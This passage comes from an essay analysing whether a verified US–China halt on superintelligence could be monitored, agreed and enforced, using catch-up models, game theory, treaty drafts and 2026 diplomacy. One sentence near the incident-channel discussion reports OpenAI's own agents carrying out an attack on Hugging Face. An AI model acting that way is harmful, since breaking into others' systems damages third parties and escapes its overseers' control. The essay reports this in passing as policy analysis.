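The model measures AI capability on a scale, F, from 0 to 1. At 0, AI can do the engineering work of machine learning by itself. At 1, it is better than the best human scientists in every field. The leader's capability grows at the rate

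dF/dt = φ(F) × (xK)^ε

K is the country's total compute, which doubles every six months, and x is the share of it that goes to capability research. The exponent ε is one half, so a country needs four times the research compute to go twice as fast. φ(F) represents AI speeding up AI research, which makes the same compute ten times as productive at F = 1 as at F = 0. During the pause, x is zero and F stays constant, but K continues to grow.

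The follower's capability, F_B, has two sources of growth:

dF_B/dt = a × e^(γt) × φ(F_B)/φ(0) + δ × (F − F_B)

The term before the plus sign is the follower's own research. It starts at a low speed, a, and its capacity doubles every year because compute doubles every six months and ε is one half. The term after the plus sign is diffusion, the ideas that reach the follower from the leader. Each month, diffusion closes a fraction δ, about 10.6 percent, of the gap between them. This term is zero once the follower catches up, because it has nothing left to copy.

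The follower begins about 0.058 behind on the scale. If it breaks the agreement on the agreement's first day, it initially gains about 0.0062 a month from diffusion and about 0.0014 from its own research. It catches up in 12 months, rather than the under eight that this pace implies, because diffusion weakens as the gap narrows. A leader that pauses with a six-month lead therefore has a year to respond.

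If the follower waits until month 24 and then secretly starts, the gap is still 0.058, because both sides have kept to the agreement. But compute has doubled four times, to 16 times its starting level, so the follower's own research is four times as fast, at about 0.0056 a month. It now catches up in 5.74 months. The leader would have lost half of its time to respond, but anyone comparing the two countries' best models would see no change.

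A fixed rule about detection therefore goes out of date. Inspectors who take ten months to find a project are fast enough at the start, when the follower needs 12 months, but too slow at month 12, when it needs 8.61.

### When the monitoring stops being worth it

Gan then asks how long two self-interested governments would accept the agreement. He scores each outcome. If both countries keep the pause, each gets 2.5, and if they race, each gets 1.0. If one country breaks out and its rival doesn't respond in time, the first gets 3.2 and the rival gets 0.6. If the rival finds out in time, it restarts its own programme and both are back in the race.

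Let p be the chance that the rival finds out in time. Cheating then scores 1.0 × p + 3.2 × (1 − p) on average, which is no better than the 2.5 from honest cooperation once p reaches 0.7/2.2, or about 32 percent. A country that cares only about its average score would therefore stay honest even if it could get away with cheating two times in three.

Neither country will spend more on monitoring than the 1.5 points it gains from the pause. At Gan's assumed price, that pays for a rate of about 0.056 findings a month, or one every 18 months on average. At that rate, monitoring takes 6.89 months to reach a 32 percent chance of catching a project, a period called the critical response window. If the follower can catch up faster than that, reaching a 32 percent chance in time would cost the countries more than the agreement is worth to them. The follower's catch-up time falls below 6.89 months at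 month 18.9 of the pause.

The table gives the catch-up times from the model and the monthly chance of detection that they imply for two different aims.

| Month of the pause | Catch-up time (months) | Monthly detection chance that deters cheating | Monthly chance for 90 percent detection in time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.00 | 3.1% | 17% |
| 6 | 10.25 | 3.7% | 20% |
| 12 | 8.61 | 4.4% | 23% |
| 18 | 7.10 | 5.2% | 28% |
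| 24 | 5.74 | 6.5% | 33% |

The large difference between the last two columns matters for a guarantee, because enough monitoring to make cheating a bad bet still lets a determined cheat succeed 68 percent of the time. That would do little to reassure a frightened general, and it might not deter a leader who likes to gamble. To be 90 percent sure of detection within the critical window, the two countries would need six times as much monitoring as Gan's governments are willing to buy. Even on the first day, they would need more than three times as much.

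### How much the date depends on the inputs

The figure of 18.9 months depends on assumptions, so it is not a forecast of how long a treaty would last. The six-month lag and the 12-month catch-up time are judgements from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit research group, and Gan chose the scores himself. He writes that the values he puts on survival and on strategic control are not based on evidence. Changing one assumption at a time moves the date a lot.

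| Assumption changed | Last month at which cooperation holds |
|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
| Both countries do the same safety research and verify it | 25.5 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | Never holds |
| Restarting takes two months after detection | 10.9 |
| Compute doubles every three months | 10.9 |
| The leader would get 55 percent of the control in a race, not half | 10.8 |
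| The follower has as much compute as the leader and no diffusion | Never holds |
| The countries are equal, and a 12-month lead is decisive | 12.4 |

Verified safety research makes the pause safer and therefore more valuable, so both countries have more to lose by cheating and more reason to pay for inspections. Gan's simulation suggests that matching the follower's safety work to the leader's cuts the risk of catastrophe during a 36-month pause by 32 percent. Applying that cut to the risk in his scoring shortens the critical window to 5.44 months. The cost of checking the safety work could cancel some of the gain. If checking costs half as much as monitoring, the agreement lasts almost as long as the 36-month pause. After month 31.8, the follower would not have time to catch up before the leader's scheduled restart.

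The result is also fragile in ways the table doesn't show. Scher and colleagues think the nearest Chinese company would catch a paused United States in about six months, half of Gan's figure. If they are right, the window starts out shorter than 6.89 months, and the agreement never works under Gan's other assumptions. Gan also assumes lower risks of catastrophe than the scenario he took his dates from, which gives a full-speed race a 75 percent chance of catastrophe. At that level of risk, the leader would rather let the follower win than restart the race, so its threat to restart isn't credible until safety research has made racing less dangerous. In that case, cooperation holds only from month 6.1 to month 10.4.

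Gan may also overstate the danger by treating the agreement as lost once the follower passes the leader's frozen level. In his simulation, a leader that waits out the full 36 months while the follower cheats still reaches the top of the scale first, at month 39.6, because its research is much faster. So the model fits better if a brief lead is enough to do lasting harm, perhaps through a cyberattack, than if only the finished superintelligence matters.

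In Gan's model, the window shrinks because the follower's compute grows, which speeds up its research. If inspectors tracked every new chip, a secret project would have only the chips it had hidden at the start, and those wear out. With its compute held constant, the follower in Gan's equations would need about 15 months to catch up, whenever in the pause it started. Tracking chips would therefore stop the window from shrinking for a hidden project, but not for a government that throws out the inspectors and takes over its own declared data centres, where chips have been accumulating. Capping chip production would help against both.

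### Plan A

Those inputs come from *AI 2040*, the best-known detailed plan for a verified slowdown. The AI Futures Project published it in July 2026, after becoming famous for *AI 2027*, a story in which AI development runs out of control. The group calls the plan Plan A and describes it as a recommendation, not a prediction. It expects superintelligence in 2030 unless the American and Chinese governments act decisively, and its plan would delay superintelligence to 2040. According to Axios' *First look* (2026), the group thinks that people can slow superintelligence down but can't prevent it.

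In Plan A, the United States and China make a deal in 2029 that lets AI improve under a ceiling that rises at the same rate for both. In 2035 they pause at about the level of the best human experts and use those systems to work on safety, and in 2040 they resume development. Both countries declare their compute, inspectors count chips and audit data centres, training happens only in audited clusters, and each side can see the other's AI research. This is looser than the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, which stops progress almost at once.

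In *Introducing Plan A* (Astral Codex Ten, 2026), Scott Alexander, a blogger who wrote parts of the scenario, describes the case that cheating could be detected. Most AI chips are in giant data centres that are easy to find, and the two governments could trace the rest through the sales records of Nvidia, TSMC and other companies. The team estimates that the governments could locate 98.5 percent of existing chips. Even if China hid all of the remaining 1.5 percent and used them to train a dangerous military AI, the team calculates that the project would need more than ten years to gain a decisive advantage. The plan would be finished by about then.

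The AI Futures Project estimates a less than 10 percent chance that a covert project would both stay hidden and progress fast enough to win, and concludes that trying would not be worthwhile. Limiting covert projects to a 10 percent success rate is respectable, but it is not a guarantee by itself. In the earlier example of ten actors over twenty years, each actor's yearly chance of success had to be at most 0.05 percent. If one attempt in ten succeeded, each actor could try only once every 200 years on average to stay within that limit.

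In January 2026 the world had about 15 million H100-equivalents, so accounting for 98.5 percent of them would have left 225,000 missing. Epoch AI's lowest estimate of the chips smuggled into China by then is 290,000. Governments would therefore have to find many chips that have already disappeared, which is plausible only if China's police help to look. By 2029 the world total will probably be many times larger, and the same smuggled chips could make up less than 1.5 percent of it. But a hidden project's computing power depends on how many chips it has, and the number of smuggled chips would fall only as they broke down.

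The estimate of more than a decade is harder to judge. If training a superintelligence takes 10²⁷ operations, as in the earlier illustration, 225,000 H100s at half speed could do it in about seven weeks. The long delay therefore has to come from the research before the final run, including failed experiments. The estimate is reasonable if progress depends mainly on having a lot of compute for experiments, but much too optimistic if only a few ideas are missing, or if someone leaks them.

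Gan's 12 months and Plan A's decade don't contradict each other, because they have different end points. Gan's follower only has to reach a level the leader has already reached, and it does so mostly by using the leader's ideas. Plan A's hidden project has to go beyond everyone else, with nobody to copy. Since Plan A makes its AI systems available to everyone, Gan's case of two equal countries is probably the closer match. In that case, an agreement lasts 12.4 months if a 12-month lead is decisive and 22.8 months if a cheat must cover the whole 18-month stretch to F = 1. Plan A's pause lasts 60 months. For an agreement to last that long, the governments would need much cheaper monitoring than Gan assumes, slower growth in compute, or a stronger reason to cooperate.

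A reader of the AI Futures Project's blog argued that slowing America down could be a goal in itself. China could sign the agreement, run a secret project, and come out ahead even if the project never succeeded, because American progress would have slowed. This is a strong point, because a secret project can be too slow to succeed and still go unnoticed, which leaves its owner with all the benefits of the agreement. A low chance of winning therefore makes a secret project not worth trying only if the other side would probably catch it and make its owner regret it.

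Another reader questioned whether auditors could detect an AI model's lies by examining its internal workings. This reader said that an Anthropic paper of July 2026 found that researchers can read less than a tenth of a model's activity this way, and that they can alter what that part shows. A government that wanted to deceive auditors could use the rest. A third reader expected new kinds of hardware in the early 2030s to be millions of times more efficient for some tasks, which would make the register of today's chips nearly useless. The timing is speculative, but Alexander accepts the general worry. He writes that once academic-grade hardware can train a dangerous AI, a deal between countries that don't trust each other becomes impossible, which is one of his reasons for wanting the job done within a decade or two.

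He also says the equipment for monitoring data centres could be ready in one to two years, which is sooner than Harack and colleagues expect. If the deal starts in 2029, governments would have to begin paying for this work very soon.

### MIRI's answer to the charge that countries would cheat

MIRI, which published the stricter draft treaty, has replied to the objection that China would sign and then start a secret project. Its reply relies on monitoring chips and research at the same time, to make such a project hard to run, and on threatening whoever gets caught, rather than on trusting China.

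Its author guesses that between 10,000 and 500,000 H100-equivalents would escape the search for existing chips, while inspectors would catch practically all new ones. He stresses that nobody knows the real number. In the illustration of a run of 10²⁷ operations, 10,000 chips would need more than three years and 500,000 would need 23 days. Inspectors would probably find the smaller project in time even with mediocre detection, but stopping the larger one would depend on finding it before training starts.

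The reply about research relies on how few people drive progress. The author guesses that if the 500 most important researchers stopped working on frontier AI, progress in methods would fall to about a third of its present rate. Inspectors would then have to account for 500 named people, which is manageable. He admits that these are gut estimates and that MIRI has no precise definition of forbidden research yet. He also admits that verification would become harder if AI systems began to do the research, which is one of his main reasons for wanting an agreement soon.

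Much of the argument rests on what governments would believe. MIRI expects that leaders who thought superintelligence would probably kill everyone would accept very intrusive inspections and spend billions improving them. If milder checks left doubts, these leaders would insist on harsher ones, backed by a threat to destroy the suspect's data centres. The author calls this "verification at gunpoint".

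The premise may well be true of two governments that are equally afraid. But the government most likely to cheat is one that doubts the danger and sees only the advantage of being first, and it would resist the inspections that might expose it. Still, if a country agrees to challenge inspections and then turns inspectors away from a particular building, its rivals learn where to look months before they could have proved anything.

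A reader of the reply worried about groups that would never sign, such as drug cartels. Cartels have money, an interest in unusual weapons and experience evading the police, and a ban might leave idle chips for them to buy and unemployed researchers for them to hire. MIRI's author agreed that the problem was serious, but answered that few chips would be idle because most would stay in legal use under monitoring, and that governments would treat recruitment by a cartel much as they treat recruitment by terrorists. A cartel would also need a frontier research team, which is harder to assemble than a smuggling network.

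The parties would still have to estimate how far an undiscovered project might have got. Without frontier research of their own, they would know less reliably each year what a given number of chips can do, which would make their estimate of the response window less reliable too. One suggestion is a "shadow" project, in which the international authority uses only as many chips as it thinks a cheat could have and sees how far it gets under close supervision. MIRI's author has mixed feelings about this and would leave the decision to the negotiators. A shadow project resembles hiring hackers to test a bank's security, but it could also lead the authority to build the AI that the treaty forbids in response to a rival project that doesn't exist.

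## Whether rival states would agree and keep to it

Good detection of violations won't help if governments never sign an agreement. Each government will compare what it expects from a halt with what it expects from a race, and its choice will depend on what it thinks its rival will do. Game theory models such choices mathematically. The models leave out most of politics, but building one requires stating exactly, in numbers, what each side wants and fears. Much of the disagreement over whether a halt is possible is about a few of those numbers.

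### Rivals who know too much about each other

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; journal version 2016) presents an early model of an AI race, in which several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a randomly assigned capability between 0 and μ and chooses a safety level between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score wins. If the winner chose a safety level of 0.7, its AI has a 70 percent chance of succeeding and a 30 percent chance of causing a disaster.

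Each team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's success at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. At e = 1, a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. The paper works out the Nash equilibrium, a set of choices from which no team can gain by changing only its own, for three cases that differ in what the teams know. With μ = 2, the formulas give these chances of disaster:

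| | No team knows any capability, even its own | Each team knows only its own | Every team knows every capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, full enmity (e = 1) | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Two teams, half enmity (e = 0.5) | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| Five teams, full enmity | 60% | 67% | 67% |

Suppose two hostile teams know nothing about their capabilities. A team that cuts its safety level by 0.01 raises its chance of winning by half a percentage point. But it would have won half the time anyway, and in those cases its chance of disaster is now one percentage point higher. This added risk cancels the gain, so the team has no reason to cut safety.

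If they learn that one of them is ahead by 0.1, the weaker team could overtake by cutting its safety level by a little more than 0.1, so the stronger team cuts too. Both keep cutting until the stronger team's safety level is 0.1, and it wins with a 90 percent chance of disaster. The weaker team stops there because catching up would mean giving up safety completely, and winning would then bring certain disaster.

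In the model by Armstrong and colleagues, the teams are already racing and cannot make agreements, and information hurts them because it shows how close the race is. Inspections would give rival states the same knowledge, but it does no harm during a halt that both sides keep. It becomes dangerous if the halt fails, because two governments that had inspected each other for years would start racing knowing exactly how far apart they were. Armstrong and colleagues add in a note that secrecy makes trust, and therefore agreement, harder to reach.

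Inspections should reveal whether a rival is complying and as little as possible about how capable it is. A shared data centre that releases only test results comes close to this. The chip register in the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues reveals too much, because each side learns how much computing power the other has.

A related problem is that monitoring has to reveal enough to prove compliance but not enough to threaten the security of the state being watched. The political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman see this as the main reason arms control is so rare. The problem is hardest to solve when a technology's civilian and military versions look alike and are both widely used, as with AI in general. Katzke and Futerman think a superintelligence project would be easier to monitor because it would stand out and nobody would depend on it yet. Governments could also keep the largest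 training clusters away from the computers that run military AI.

Their argument works best for a ban on very large projects. The draft treaty's limit of 10²⁴ operations is lower than the compute used to train some models that anyone can download, so inspectors would see a lot of ordinary work. A low limit makes cheating harder but exposes more secrets, which gives governments a reason not to sign.

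### A choice between racing and pausing

In the model by Armstrong and colleagues, a disaster is never worse for a team than the victory of a rival it hates. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, drop that restriction. Two states each choose to race or to pause, and losing control of a superintelligence can be much worse than losing to the rival. The paper is a preprint without peer review, and two of its seven authors have posts at the Future of Life Institute, which has called for a ban on superintelligence. It uses four variables:

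- The capability gap (Δ) is how far the frontrunner is ahead of the laggard.
- The winner's advantage (W) runs from 0 to 1. At 1, the loser gets nothing.
- The cost of losing control (C) falls on both states. A safe win is worth 1, so C = 2 means a catastrophe is twice as bad as a safe win is good.
- Technological uncertainty (σ) is doubt about whether and when anyone can build superintelligence. More of it makes the frontrunner less sure of winning.

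The paper assumes that a state that pauses takes full precautions, while one that races and wins has a 15 percent chance of losing control. The 15 percent is a judgement based on researchers' guesses in surveys, including the 2023 survey that Scher and colleagues cite and an older one in which the average estimate for bad or extremely bad outcomes was 31 percent.

Let s be a state's own safety level and r its rival's, with 1 for pausing and 0.85 for racing. The state's expected payoff is

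P(win) × [s − (1 − s)C] + P(lose) × [r(1 − W) − (1 − r)C]

Take two equally capable states (Δ = 0) with W = 1 and σ = 0.1. If they make the same choice, each has an even chance of winning. A state that races alone gains a speed advantage of 0.15/0.1 = 1.5, which raises its chance of winning to 1/(1 + e^−1.5), or about 82 percent. The payoffs are then:

- Both pause: 0.5
- Race while the rival pauses: 0.818 × (0.85 − 0.15C) ≈ 0.695 − 0.123C
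- Pause while the rival races: 0.182 − 0.123C
- Both race: 0.425 − 0.15C

The table gives these for four values of C. The last column shows how likely the rival must be to pause for pausing to have the better average payoff.

| C | Both pause | Race alone | Pause alone | Both race | Chance of the rival pausing needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.57 | 0.06 | 0.28 | No chance is high enough |
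| 2 | 0.50 | 0.45 | −0.06 | 0.13 | 79% |
| 5 | 0.50 | 0.08 | −0.43 | −0.33 | 20% |
| 10 | 0.50 | −0.53 | −1.04 | −1.08 | None |

When C is below about 1.6, each state does better by racing whatever its rival does, so both race. Roussel and colleagues call this outcome Preemption. When C is above about 8.9, each state does better by pausing even if its rival races, so both pause, which they call Safe Harmony. Between those values is the Trust outcome, where each state wants to pause if the other pauses and to race if the other races.

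A guarantee that the rival will not build a superintelligence changes a state's decision only in the Trust outcome. In the other outcomes, the state would race or pause regardless. In the Trust outcome, a state that fears losing control more (a higher C) needs a weaker guarantee. To pause, it must think the rival at least 79 percent likely to do the same at C = 2, but only 20 percent likely at C = 5.

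The fourth outcome, Subversion, occurs when one state has a clear lead. With a gap of 0.2, the frontrunner wins 88 percent of the time if both states race or both pause. If C is 2, the frontrunner pauses whatever the laggard does, because it will probably win anyway and racing would add danger. The laggard races because doing so raises its chance of winning from 12 percent to 38 percent.

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) had people choose between safe and unsafe development. It varied the private risk to see whether that risk, the players' own attitude to risk or their position in the race best explained their choices. The main finding was that falling behind led players to choose unsafe development. Players in an experiment are a rough stand-in for a government, but the result suggests that the country behind needs more reassurance than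 the country ahead.

Doubt about the technology makes pausing easier. At parity, raising σ from 0.1 to 0.2 lowers the value of C at which pausing beats racing from 1.6 to 0.8 if the rival pauses, and from 8.9 to 2.2 if the rival races. With σ still at 0.1, cutting the winner's advantage to 0.7 lowers the two thresholds to 0.8 and 5.9. Governments will probably become more certain about superintelligence as it gets closer, which is a reason to negotiate early.

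The model's biggest weakness for judging a ban is that its pause still ends with somebody building a safe superintelligence. When both states pause, each has an even chance of being the one to build it, which is why the payoff is 0.5. A halt that lasts for decades offers neither state that chance soon. A government that valued such a halt at 0.3 would prefer it to racing alone only if C were at least 3.2.

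### Whether racing always pays

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, thinks any arms control deal would be extremely unstable around the arrival of superintelligence, because a country could break out too easily and a rival months behind might never catch up. *The AI race is not a prisoner's dilemma*, a forum post that disputes this view, quotes him and a similar argument from Hunter Ash. Ash points out that a country can build nuclear weapons without using them and can fire back if attacked. He thinks building a superintelligence and using it are the same act, so a country that finds out too late has nothing to retaliate with. He thinks holding back makes sense only if the chance of disaster is well above 50 percent.

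This would make the race a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by breaking an agreement whatever the other does, although both would prefer that everyone kept it. The forum post replies with a simple model. If nobody builds a superintelligence, each side gets 0. Building one safely is worth W to the winner and −W to the loser, and a disaster is worth −D to both. If the chance of disaster is q, a state that builds alone expects

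(1 − q)W − qD

which is worse than 0 when q is greater than W/(W + D). Ash's 50 percent is right only if a disaster is exactly as bad as winning is good. If it is nine times as bad, a 10 percent chance is enough to make a state hold back when its rival does, and if it is 99 times as bad, 1 percent is enough.

The game is still a trust problem, but Ash's worry about losing matters because a state that fears losing more needs a better guarantee that its rival will hold back. Suppose the chance of disaster is 15 percent and a disaster is nine times as bad as winning is good. A state should then hold back if it thinks its rival is at least 63 percent likely to do the same. If losing is three times as bad as winning is good, the figure rises to 77 percent.

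Katzke and Futerman argue that a race defeats itself, and they think both countries would rather hold back if they trusted each other. If their example scores are read to match their description of the game, each state gets 10 if both hold back, 1 if both race, 2 for racing alone and 0 for holding back alone. With those scores, a state should hold back if it sees more than a one-in-nine chance that the other will.

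In a much less encouraging example from the same paper, Washington thinks it has a 90 percent chance of controlling a superintelligence, and that if it doesn't build one, there is a 20 percent chance that China will. If Washington sees Chinese domination as just as bad as human extinction, it builds, because a 10 percent risk is better than a 20 percent one. It would hold back only if it thought the chance of China building one was below 10 percent, so the guarantee has to be more than 90 percent reliable. Governments that are more confident in their own safety need a stronger guarantee, so one that put its risk of losing control at 1 percent would need a guarantee more than 99 percent reliable.

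The 11 percent and 90 percent figures differ because the two examples count different things. The scores include the danger of war and of a small group seizing power at home, and they put mutual restraint far ahead of anything else. The example about Washington leaves those dangers out. Katzke and Futerman conclude that verification could be far from perfect and still work, but this holds only if leaders share their view of how bad a race would be.

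Some leaders may have personal reasons to race. A reader of the LessWrong version of the forum post pointed out that building superintelligence quickly could let an ageing politician or executive live more or less forever. The reader also thought a rival's victory might be less terrible than people fear, since the two sides share many values, which would make losing easier to accept. By contrast, Katzke and Futerman quote the physicist Arthur Compton, who was discussing the fear that the first atomic test might set the atmosphere on fire, as saying that it would be better to accept Nazi slavery than to risk ending mankind.

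Leonard Dung and Max Hellrigel-Holderbaum, in *Against racing to AGI* (2025), also reject the prisoner's dilemma as a model of the AI race. They think that people overestimate the gains from winning and that a country that races makes its opponent more likely to race too. The prisoner's dilemma leaves out the second effect because both sides choose at the same time.

RAND researchers are more cautious. Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, find that countries tend to speed up when the benefits of being first seem to outweigh the risks of hurrying. Cooperation becomes more stable when the risks seem larger, although countries may still race. Their basic model assumes that exactly one country will build AGI, so it compares a careful race with a reckless one and is of little use for judging a ban. Another RAND paper, Root's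 *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (2026), finds that dangers that build up over time, such as misuse and the spread of the technology, could create the conditions for cooperation.

### Why a halt might not last

A government that signs because a halt suits it may later find that the halt no longer does. Roussel and colleagues expect that, in a race that unfolds over time, pausing would make sense only until getting ahead of the rival offered a greater gain than more safety work.

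Under their formula, if safety research during the halt cut the risk of racing from 15 percent to 5 percent, pausing would beat racing alone only if C were at least 2.9, up from 1.6. A government that put C at 2 would keep the agreement at the start and break it after the research succeeded. Breaking it would be less dangerous by then, but the rival would still face defeat and might still attack. In Gan's model, by contrast, verified safety research gives both sides more reason to keep the agreement, because it makes the pause itself safer.

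Leaders also change. A twenty-year halt would cover five American presidential terms, and each president would have to agree that it was still worth keeping. Roussel and colleagues treat each country as one rational player, but they admit that a governing party facing an election may prefer short-term gains to the country's long-term interests. The two governments may also see the risk differently. If Washington estimates C at 5 and Beijing estimates it at 1, Washington has a trust problem but Beijing prefers to race, so better inspections would only confirm Washington's fears.

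More countries would make the halt harder to keep. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) cites a 2020 study that counted 72 AGI research programmes in 37 countries, several of them involving people who dismissed safety concerns. Most such programmes could never afford a frontier training run. But the paper argues that developers willing to abandon safety may succeed first, and this applies to any programme that could afford one. Even careful developers are likely to disagree about what is safe.

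Katzke and Futerman say that no realistic public promise would by itself change a government's calculation when it believes its survival is at stake. Verification, by contrast, lets each side see that the other has not started to race. The two authors expect verification to matter most at the beginning, and trust to grow as each side watches the other comply.

### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

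Trump and Xi met in Beijing in May 2026, in Washington in September and in Shenzhen on 19 November, and expected to meet again in Miami in December. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, reported that the September meeting set up regular talks, with the next round due by November. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) gives both governments' accounts, which describe an exchange of views on risks and benefits and a channel for reporting incidents. The U.S. account calls the subject "super intelligence", while the Chinese account calls it AI.

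War on the Rocks describes these steps as confidence-building measures, voluntary arrangements that help rivals avoid misunderstandings. They do not restrain either country's AI development or change the balance of power. In the models above, they could raise each side's estimate of how likely the other is to cooperate, but only slightly, because neither side has promised to stop anything.

The incident channel is also still rudimentary. Paul Triolo, a consultant who follows Chinese technology policy, told VOA that both governments would first need rules requiring AI companies to report serious incidents to them. They would then have to agree on which incidents to report to each other, and would probably need technical staff to run the channel. One likely use would be to report an AI agent breaking into computers in the other country. Governments can only share what they know, and in July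 OpenAI took ten days from the start of the attack on Hugging Face to work out that its own agents were responsible.

Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, thinks the September results may be close to the most that relations between America and China now allow. He says America leads in AI, but China is close enough to believe it can catch up. Roussel and colleagues find that the temptation to race is strongest in roughly this situation.

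Before the Shenzhen meeting, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent expected the United States and China to share methods for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Comparing methods could help later inspectors, who will need tests that both countries accept, but it would not commit either country to act on a bad result.

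After Trump and Xi met, Bessent said they had agreed that AI should not act autonomously in major military actions. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) also reports the account from China's state news agency, Xinhua, in which Xi told Trump that the countries should work together to prevent security risks and keep AI under human control. Xinhua's account is vaguer and describes a statement by Xi, not a joint agreement. If the two governments describe the same conversation differently, they are a long way from agreeing on a text that inspectors could apply.

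The two countries are still in conflict over chips. Three days before the meeting, Washington announced new limits on renting advanced chips to Chinese companies, and Beijing threatened countermeasures. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* reports that China, in its account of the meeting, called for more coordination on AI safety but did not mention the chip dispute. The article adds that what the incident system will cover and how it will work remain unclear. Military contacts have gone somewhat further. According to Global Times' *China, US hold military maritime safety talks in Shanghai* (2026), officers from both countries met in Washington in early November to discuss crisis communication, and the leaders agreed to write an action plan for "strategic stability". Those talks could help contain an accident, but they don't limit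 AI development.

In Shenzhen, Trump also said that the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation or anything to control or stifle" the technology, VOA reported. He called it "almost completely good", with some bad elements that need watching. A leader with this view probably expects fairly little harm from losing control of AI, and if the expected harm is low enough, the models predict a race whatever China promises. In its accounts of the September and November meetings, China mentions human control and preventing misuse, which is also far from an offer to stop.

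### What companies have promised

American companies have made more specific promises than their government, but competition has already weakened one of them. Anthropic had promised to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards, but it dropped that pledge in February 2026. Semafor reported that the company would no longer pause without a significant lead over its competitors. Roussel and colleagues' frontrunner behaves in much the same way, since a clear lead makes pausing less risky.

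In September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He proposed that companies let outside evaluators work inside them, that the industry coordinate the pace of development, and that governments cooperate worldwide. Anthropic committed to the evaluators without waiting for anyone else, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to do the same. There is no comparable commitment to coordinate the pace of development, which would restrict the companies much more.

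Later that month Trump and six companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. According to AP, it covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee. It is voluntary, and no court can enforce it.

| Step | Limits on building or using AI | Who can check |
|---|---|---|
| US–China dialogue and incident channel | None | Nobody |
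| Shenzhen understanding on military decisions | No autonomous AI in major military actions, by Bessent's account | Nobody |
| American chip controls | Limits on China's computing power, without its consent | American officials |
| Anthropic's revised safety policy | The company decides when to pause | Mainly the company |
| Outside evaluators inside companies | None by themselves | The evaluators |
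| White House accord | Internal controls, with no legal force | An outside auditor |

Of the steps in the table, only the use of evaluators and auditors adds a new way of checking AI developers, and they would report on American companies. China would need some way to confirm their findings before it could rely on them, and nothing similar lets Washington check Chinese companies. The only step that limits computing power is one the United States imposed on China, so it gives Beijing no assurance and probably makes it more suspicious.

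### Whether public opinion could change the calculation

Roussel and colleagues argue that the perceived harm from losing control of AI is growing, which would make a halt easier to reach. They first cite open letters. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute called for a six-month pause on training systems more powerful than GPT-4, and more than 30,000 people signed. Two months later hundreds of researchers and the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepMind signed a statement that the risk of extinction from AI deserved the same priority as pandemics and nuclear war. In October 2025 the institute called for a ban on superintelligence until there is strong public support for building it and broad scientific agreement that it will be safe.

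The companies whose leaders signed the 2023 statement kept building larger models. That fits both a prisoner's dilemma and a trust problem, in which people may sincerely fear the result of a race and still join it. The letters therefore can't show which game the companies think they are playing.

American polls show wide support for caution. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the issue, found that 64 percent of Americans think nobody should develop superintelligence until it is demonstrably safe and controllable. Other polls also found concern about AI. The forum post on the prisoner's dilemma cites a Pew survey from February 2026, in which 63 percent said AI was advancing too quickly and 2 percent too slowly. It also cites a Yahoo News/YouGov poll in which 53 percent thought it at least somewhat likely that AI would destroy humanity someday. An AI agent gathered the Pew and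 YouGov figures for the post's author.

These surveys asked different questions, so they don't show how quickly concern is growing. As reported, they also didn't ask people to choose between a halt and letting China get ahead, the choice opponents of a ban emphasise. The American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, argued that a ban would give China an enormous advantage, and noted that the head of Alibaba had announced a plan for superintelligence backed by more than $53 billion. Its objection is to America stopping alone, so a verified halt by both countries would answer most of it.

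Roussel and colleagues also cite what governments did from 2023 on. Twenty-eight countries signed a declaration on AI risks at a British summit that November, and several set up safety institutes. President Joe Biden ordered developers to share safety test results with the government, but Donald Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office. Governments can become less concerned about the risk as well as more, as American policy did after one election.

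Some American politicians now want much more. In November, Yassamin Ansari, a Democratic congresswoman, called for Congress to pause advanced AI development and ban superintelligence without waiting for 2027. If enough voters agreed, a future president might find it easier to sign a halt than to refuse one. Xi faces no comparable vote, and the polls don't measure Chinese opinion. American voters could therefore push their government into an agreement without making it any more confident that China would comply.

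## Enforcing a ban without starting a war

If inspectors find a secret data centre, or a government expels them and openly starts training a forbidden system, the guarantee depends on whether somebody can stop the project. The quickest way to stop it is to attack it, but the guarantee was supposed to make attacks unnecessary. If the cheat is a company or a weak country, the police or stronger governments can shut the project down. Stopping the United States or China would be much harder, since each has nuclear weapons and could fight back.

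### The ladder in the draft treaty

The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues places force at the end of a series of milder steps. A country that suspects another of a violation notifies it, and the suspected country must acknowledge the message within 36 hours and explain itself within five days. If the explanation is unconvincing, the accuser can go to the treaty's Executive Council, which at first has only two members, the United States and China. The Council can call a challenge inspection, and the host country then has 24 hours to let the inspectors in. During those hours, officials may watch the site and search anyone who leaves it.

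If the Council finds a violation, it can demand more monitoring, make the violator give up chips, call for sanctions, or recommend what the draft calls Protective Actions. These include cyberattacks to sabotage a project, chip seizures, and military strikes on data centres. Except in an emergency, governments should first try trade restrictions, limits on the violator's assets, visa bans, and an appeal to the UN Security Council.

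Export controls mainly target countries that never sign. Members could refuse to sell them chips and stop them from renting chips or using AI models over the internet. These controls are probably the most effective step short of force, because so few companies make the chips. They would work least well against China, which is building its own chip supply chain.

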